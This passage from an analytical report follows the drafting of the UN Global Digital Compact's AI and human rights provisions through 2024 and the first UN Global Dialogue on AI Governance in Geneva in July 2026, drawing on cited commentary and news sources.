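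The best argument for a UN role in AI is that most countries are left out of the other forums. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the G7, the G20, the OECD and the World Economic Forum, where much of the earlier work on AI took place, as "comparatively exclusive forums". In its final report of September 2024, the Advisory Body found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. Those countries will still be affected by rules they had no part in writing. The multistakeholder model does not solve this by itself, since a meeting open to every company and university still favours those that can afford to attend.

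Civil society was also divided. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of digital rights groups, answered the engineers in August 2024. It praised their work on the internet and wanted them in the talks, but supported the Compact as an agreement among governments. According to Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today*, the coalition thought that existing arrangements had let large technology companies take over a once-open internet. The same outlet reports that Cerf backtracked in a letter to the co-facilitators on 19 August, but he was writing for the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, so his own opinion may not have changed. Bot Populi's *Global digital compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* attacks Rev 4 for leaving too much to the market, a criticism that is hard to reconcile with the fear of a UN takeover.

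The engineers got most of what they wanted on internet governance. Rev 3, which came out ten days after their letter, names companies, civil society and the technical community as full participants. The final text adds that internet governance must remain "multi-stakeholder in nature". It also refers to "enhanced cooperation", an older UN phrase that governments use when they want a larger role for states, so the G77 and China gained something too. The result on AI was more mixed, with a UN meeting that is open to every government but also includes other participants.

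### The rules and the preparations

The General Assembly set the dialogue's rules in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the panel (79/325). United Nations (2026) describes the dialogue as a platform where governments and others discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold "open, transparent, and inclusive discussions". This description does not mention any power to negotiate rules. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the resolution scheduled the first session alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, in line with the Compact's requirement that the dialogue be held in the margins of other meetings.

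The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the preparations. Consultations began in January 2026, and the co-chairs invited governments and outside groups to apply to lead the thematic discussions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes: AI's social and economic effects; the gap between countries in access to AI; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. The third theme returned safety to the agenda two years after the co-facilitators had removed it from the dialogue clause.

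The consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This fits the idea that many governments had higher priorities than safety standards, though it does not prove that this is why the standards disappeared from the drafts in 2024.

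Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that co-chair López wanted tangible outcomes. The other co-chair, Tammsaar, told ITU (2026) that the meeting should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 participants (the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) to more than 4,200 (EJIL: Talk!). Even by the lowest count, participants came from over 100 countries, far more than belong to the G7 or the OECD.

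The panel's members presented their preliminary report at the dialogue, so the two were linked in practice even though states had cut that link from the Compact. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Compact's "non-military domain". The European Commission's representative warned governments against a race to the bottom.

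EJIL: Talk! found little common ground in the written statements on principles, and few ideas about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. Access to the technology and the ability to govern it did recur as a theme. EJIL: Talk! saw this as the area where the dialogue could deliver commitments, because development is already a large part of the UN's work.

The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, which does not bind any government. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), reports "four areas of emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop, govern and benefit from it. Few delegations could have disagreed with these points, and López's tangible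 outcomes are hard to find in them.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, campaign groups called the global dialogue a welcome beginning and asked for a more inclusive and rights-based second session. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion of 23 July in which several participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

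Some also pointed out a weakness in the mandate. The panel's members have three-year terms, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. States will have to agree again to hold any after that. The New York session will also test Komaitis's complaint about access to UN headquarters.

### The United States and China after 2024

In 2024 the United States called new UN bodies premature. Under President Trump, it objected to them on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control. Five months later, the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, which it called an overreach of the UN's mandate.

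According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States still took part in the Geneva dialogue at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. It put more effort into Pax Silica, its own initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. At a summit in Washington in late June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at the same summit, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the dialogue, so governments evidently do not feel they have to choose between the two.

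China continued to praise the UN in public. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, serves in a personal capacity, but Xinhua reported that he said at the dialogue that China was building AI capacity in developing countries through the UN.

But China was also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, within two weeks of the Geneva meeting. A separate body is in some tension with China's position in 2024, when it wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which need not compete with the UN.

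Participants in the July discussion were unimpressed by the signatories, who included no Western countries and few African ones. They called the organisation more about appearances than clear commitments. They also expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly available models. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. This is close to the modest role the United States was prepared to accept in April 2024.

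## Human rights language and the final weeks of the talks

In late August 2024, several governments were still objecting to the Compact's human rights language, mostly in passages that apply to every digital technology. The rights wording in the AI section had barely changed since June. The co-facilitators had made the larger changes in the spring.

| Text (2024) | UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics | Gender equality in the clause on AI standards | UN advisory service on digital human rights | Military exclusion |
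|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | States "commit to adhere" to it | Yes | Guterres to propose a new service | Only in a clause on AI safety standards |
| Rev 1, 15 May | An example of "voluntary instruments" | Yes | States support a service inside the UN human rights office | None |
| Rev 2, 26 June | States take it into account | No | States take note of the office's plans | One sentence on AI, three passages on cybersecurity |
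| Rev 3, 11 July | As in Rev 2 | No | States acknowledge the office's existing work | The whole Compact |
| The Compact, 22 September | As in Rev 2 | No | As in Rev 3 | The whole Compact |

### From UNESCO's principles to human rights law

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is not binding, but it takes some firm positions, for instance that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour). Under the UN's zero draft of the Compact, states would have promised to follow the Recommendation. Rev 1 labelled it voluntary. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) describes Rev 2 as lighter in some places and stronger in others, and the UNESCO clause changed in both ways. Rev 2 removed the word "voluntary" but required states only to take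 the Recommendation "into account", which a government can do without following it.

The reference to human rights law became firmer. The AI section of the zero draft mentioned this law only in a clause on standards. From Rev 1 onwards, the text commits states to pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law". Most governments already have duties under this law, because human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them. Campaigners lost a promise to follow a voluntary text, but a clear reference to binding law seems a reasonable exchange.

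Human rights language was weakened elsewhere in the text. The zero draft called on technology companies to "incorporate human rights law and principles" into their products, but from Rev 2 onwards the text asked them only to "respect international human rights and principles", omitting the word "law". The clause on surveillance and encryption originally listed privacy, freedom of expression and due process, but from Rev 1 onwards it required only that national laws comply with "international law". The surveillance clause matters for AI because police forces use AI to recognise faces and search intercepted messages.

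Rev 2 removed the reference to gender equality from the clause on AI standards. Standards bodies would still have to uphold human rights, which include equality between the sexes, but they lost an explicit reason to check, for example, whether a recruitment system rejects more women. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), signed by nearly 40 organisations and individuals, points out that this was the only mention of gender equality in the AI section. The Compact kept its general principle on women and girls.

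The plan for the advisory service was weakened over successive drafts. Under the zero draft, Guterres would have drawn up a proposal for the General Assembly for a service that could give governments and companies practical guidance on request. In Rev 1, states backed his call for a service within the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), funded by donations. In Rev 2, they only took note of OHCHR's efforts to set one up "within existing resources", so the office would have had to fund it from its own budget. From Rev 3 onward, states acknowledged OHCHR's "ongoing efforts" to give advice through such a service, using "existing and voluntary resources". Derechos Digitales and the other signatories called this a weakening and feared that OHCHR's work on technology would "gather dust on the shelf". They were right compared with Rev 1, but Rev 3 was slightly more generous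 than Rev 2 because it allowed donations again.

### Arguments over naming human rights law

Supporters of explicit rights language wanted to use existing rules. *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), from the London-based advocacy group Global Partners Digital, recommends building on established guidance and risk assessment methods grounded in human rights law. It also asks the co-facilitators to draw on the US-led AI resolution of March 2024, which the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus.

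Human rights law also requires any government restriction on a right such as free expression to have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate. "International law" is a much wider term. It includes the principle that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs, so a government accused of spying on its citizens could cite international law in its defence. The signatories of the joint brief therefore wanted the words "human rights" added wherever a draft mentioned only international law.

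The EU also had a practical interest in a UN text based on fundamental rights, which would make its own approach to AI easier to defend abroad. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans social scoring and is designed to protect those rights. In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, an analysis of the negotiations, Surasky (2024) describes the EU as more inclined to restrict AI than either the United States or China.

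Governments on the other side objected to outside judgement of their domestic affairs. If the Compact commits a state to uphold human rights law, UN officials, other governments and campaigners can judge its policing or control of the internet against that commitment. Russia and its allies raised this objection openly at the summit in September.

Many developing countries were concerned instead that rules about AI's risks would receive more attention than access to the technology. According to Surasky, they wanted the Compact to treat AI as a global good. The co-facilitators partly addressed this concern. In Rev 1 they added the "right to development" to the Compact's human rights principle, and each draft up to Rev 3 included a promise to respect national policies and priorities. Development needs are a good reason to add funding and training to the text, but they give little reason to remove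 human rights. China's own resolution on AI capacity-building, which passed in July, included human rights language.

### Military AI

The zero draft mentioned the military once, in a clause that limited the dialogue's work on safety standards to "non-military" AI. Rev 1 dropped the exclusion. Rev 2 restored it, applying the phrase "in the non-military domain" to existing efforts on safe AI and to three passages on cybersecurity. The phrase was agreed language by June because the American AI resolution contains it.

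In Rev 3, the co-facilitators replaced all four references with one in paragraph 4, where it covers every commitment in the Compact. They also removed a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which Rev 2 had listed among the foundations of digital cooperation. The two changes are consistent, since that law is less relevant to an agreement that does not apply to armed forces, but Surasky found the combination worrying.

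The Compact does not define the "military domain". Alexander (2024), of American University, started an email discussion of Rev 4 in which one participant asked whether the phrase covered intelligence work, national security in general, or the use of soldiers against civilians during unrest. A government could use this vagueness to keep a surveillance system out of the Compact by assigning it to the defence ministry. The government's treaty obligations would still apply, because a non-binding text cannot suspend them.

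States were discussing autonomous weapons separately in Geneva. The round of 26–30 August made no progress, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a bulletin by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor emeritus of internet policy, for DENIC, Germany's domain registry.

### Who rejected Rev 3

The co-facilitators sent Rev 3 to governments under a silence procedure that ended at 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. Delegations had less than a week, including a weekend, to study it, and several objected.

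Accounts of the objections differ:

- Surasky names the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and adds that "the list goes on".
- Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), from a German liberal foundation, counts more than ten states but names none, and does not separate July from August.
- DENIC puts the failure at the end of July and does not identify the objectors.
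- DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), from a non-profit that studies the internet's naming system, quotes an unnamed government official who thought it fair to assume objections on "most issues of importance to us".

States clearly broke the silence procedure and reopened the text. On 27 July, Veni (2024) told an internet-governance mailing list that governments would meet on 19 August to discuss the disputed passages. Surasky's list of objectors is plausible because it includes governments that disagreed with each other and would have disliked different parts of the draft. But Surasky is the only source for the list, and also confuses the American and Chinese AI resolutions.

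Surasky identifies three groups of reopened paragraphs, on internet governance, AI and the follow-up to the Compact. The AI paragraphs, 49 to 56, included the commitment to human rights law, the UN's role, the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The list is probably incomplete, because it omits the paragraph on AI financing, which also changed before September. None of these accounts links a particular government to a particular paragraph, so they don't show whether the United States, for example, objected to the panel or only to the UN's role.

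The main human rights section is also missing from Surasky's list, although campaigners disliked it. Surasky quotes Konstantinos Komaitis, who called it "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations". However, apart from the paragraph on the advisory service, the section in the UN text of Rev 3 is identical to the one governments had already received in June in Rev 2.

### Rev 4 and the shutdown clause

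The co-facilitators circulated Rev 4 on 27 or 28 August and gave states until 3 p.m. on 29 August to object. States broke the silence again. DENIC reports that the objections came from Russia and members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, and were mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. DENIC is the only source here for those names. The report deserves some weight because Kleinwächter followed the talks closely and had told colleagues the deadline the day before, but it is not an official record.

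In Surasky's account, the G77 objected as a bloc in July, alongside Western governments. If DENIC is right, only some G77 members objected in August, which fits Surasky's remark that the bloc was divided.

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut in access, which governments often order during elections or protests. In every draft up to Rev 3, states promised to refrain from shutdowns and to ensure that any restrictions respected "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". Rev 2 extended the clause to other "measures that target Internet access".

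DNSRF found that Rev 4 replaced those four principles with a requirement that restrictions be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law". This was a large concession, because a government that controls its parliament can pass whatever legislation it needs. DNSRF called the change a major missed opportunity, while the objectors apparently still wanted further concessions.

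The adopted clause is shorter than either version. States promise to refrain from shutdowns and from measures targeting internet access, with no mention of when a restriction might be acceptable. The clause omits both the four principles campaigners wanted and the reference to national legislation that governments could have used as an excuse. In a separate commitment, in the text since Rev 2, states agree not to restrict the flow of information in ways that break international law. On balance, the final text was better for opponents of shutdowns than Rev 4.

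The AI section changed less in the last weeks. Alexander noted that Rev 4 kept the panel and the dialogue. Between Rev 3 and adoption, states added "Independent" to the panel's name, removed its link to the dialogue and strengthened the request for financing options. They did not change the wording on human rights law, UNESCO and AI standards. Agreement on these points had therefore lasted since Rev 2, even though states broke the silence procedure twice.

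DENIC expected bilateral talks in early September, and a new text dated 6 September soon circulated. Some observers were content to postpone the hardest questions. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society replied to Alexander that "kicking the can down the road seems the best compromise for now".

### Drafts that the UN did not publish

The UN published the zero draft, Rev 1 and Rev 2. Surasky reports that Rev 3 became known only through a leak after the silence procedure was broken. Rev 4 also leaked to campaigners, when Alexander posted a copy that had come from "a few different people".

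Between the two drafts, on 22 August, the UN technology envoy's office held a public consultation. DNSRF reports that it was the first chance for outside groups to comment since May, and that they had been "entirely blind" as to what governments disagreed about. Less than a week later, the co-facilitators circulated the new draft, Rev 4. Manushya Foundation (2024), a human rights group based in Thailand that had taken part in the consultation, complained that the draft was "quietly released". It called the Compact "a blueprint for future digital dictatorships", which is hard to reconcile with a non-binding text that commits states to uphold human rights law.

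The complaint about procedure is much stronger. Diplomats often need privacy to make concessions, but the co-facilitators could have published each draft without revealing who had objected to it. Leaks let outsiders read both drafts before the summit, but groups with good contacts saw them first. The secrecy was also hard to reconcile with the Compact's invitation to civil society to endorse it. The signatories of the joint brief asked how they could endorse "a text that has been negotiated only among States".

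### The vote on 22 September

The final text was public about a week before the summit. On the day of the summit, Russia introduced amendment A/79/L.3 to the Pact for the Future, with Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria as sponsors. It would have delayed both the Pact and the Compact annexed to it.

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the amendment stated that the UN must stay out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which already binds every member. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) adds that the sponsors also wanted to affirm the primacy of talks between governments, which would have played down the role of civil society and companies. The amendment would have had little legal effect, but governments could have cited it whenever someone criticised their conduct at home. Accepting it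 would also have reopened a package that had taken months to agree.

The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, which let states set the text aside without voting against a principle of the Charter. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, the amendment's five other sponsors and Sudan voted against it. China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Of the four countries that DENIC had named in August, only Russia and Iran opposed the motion. India and Eritrea are not listed among the votes against or the abstentions, so they did not back Russia's last-minute attempt to change the package, whatever their objections to Rev 4.

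The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) records.

### First reactions

In *A New Era in Digital Governance*, a New York University commentary published just before the summit, Wainaina and Marani (2024) welcomed the final version as a significant step forward. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reported largely positive reactions after the adoption, along with continuing criticism from civil society. The foundation itself thought the human rights language had become vaguer over successive drafts. This is true of the clauses on companies, surveillance and UNESCO's Recommendation, but the AI section's commitment to human rights law is clearer in the Compact than in the zero draft.

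Russia dissociated itself from the Compact, but China welcomed it the day after its adoption. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, promised to promote digital governance "with the UN as the main channel", the phrase China had used in April.
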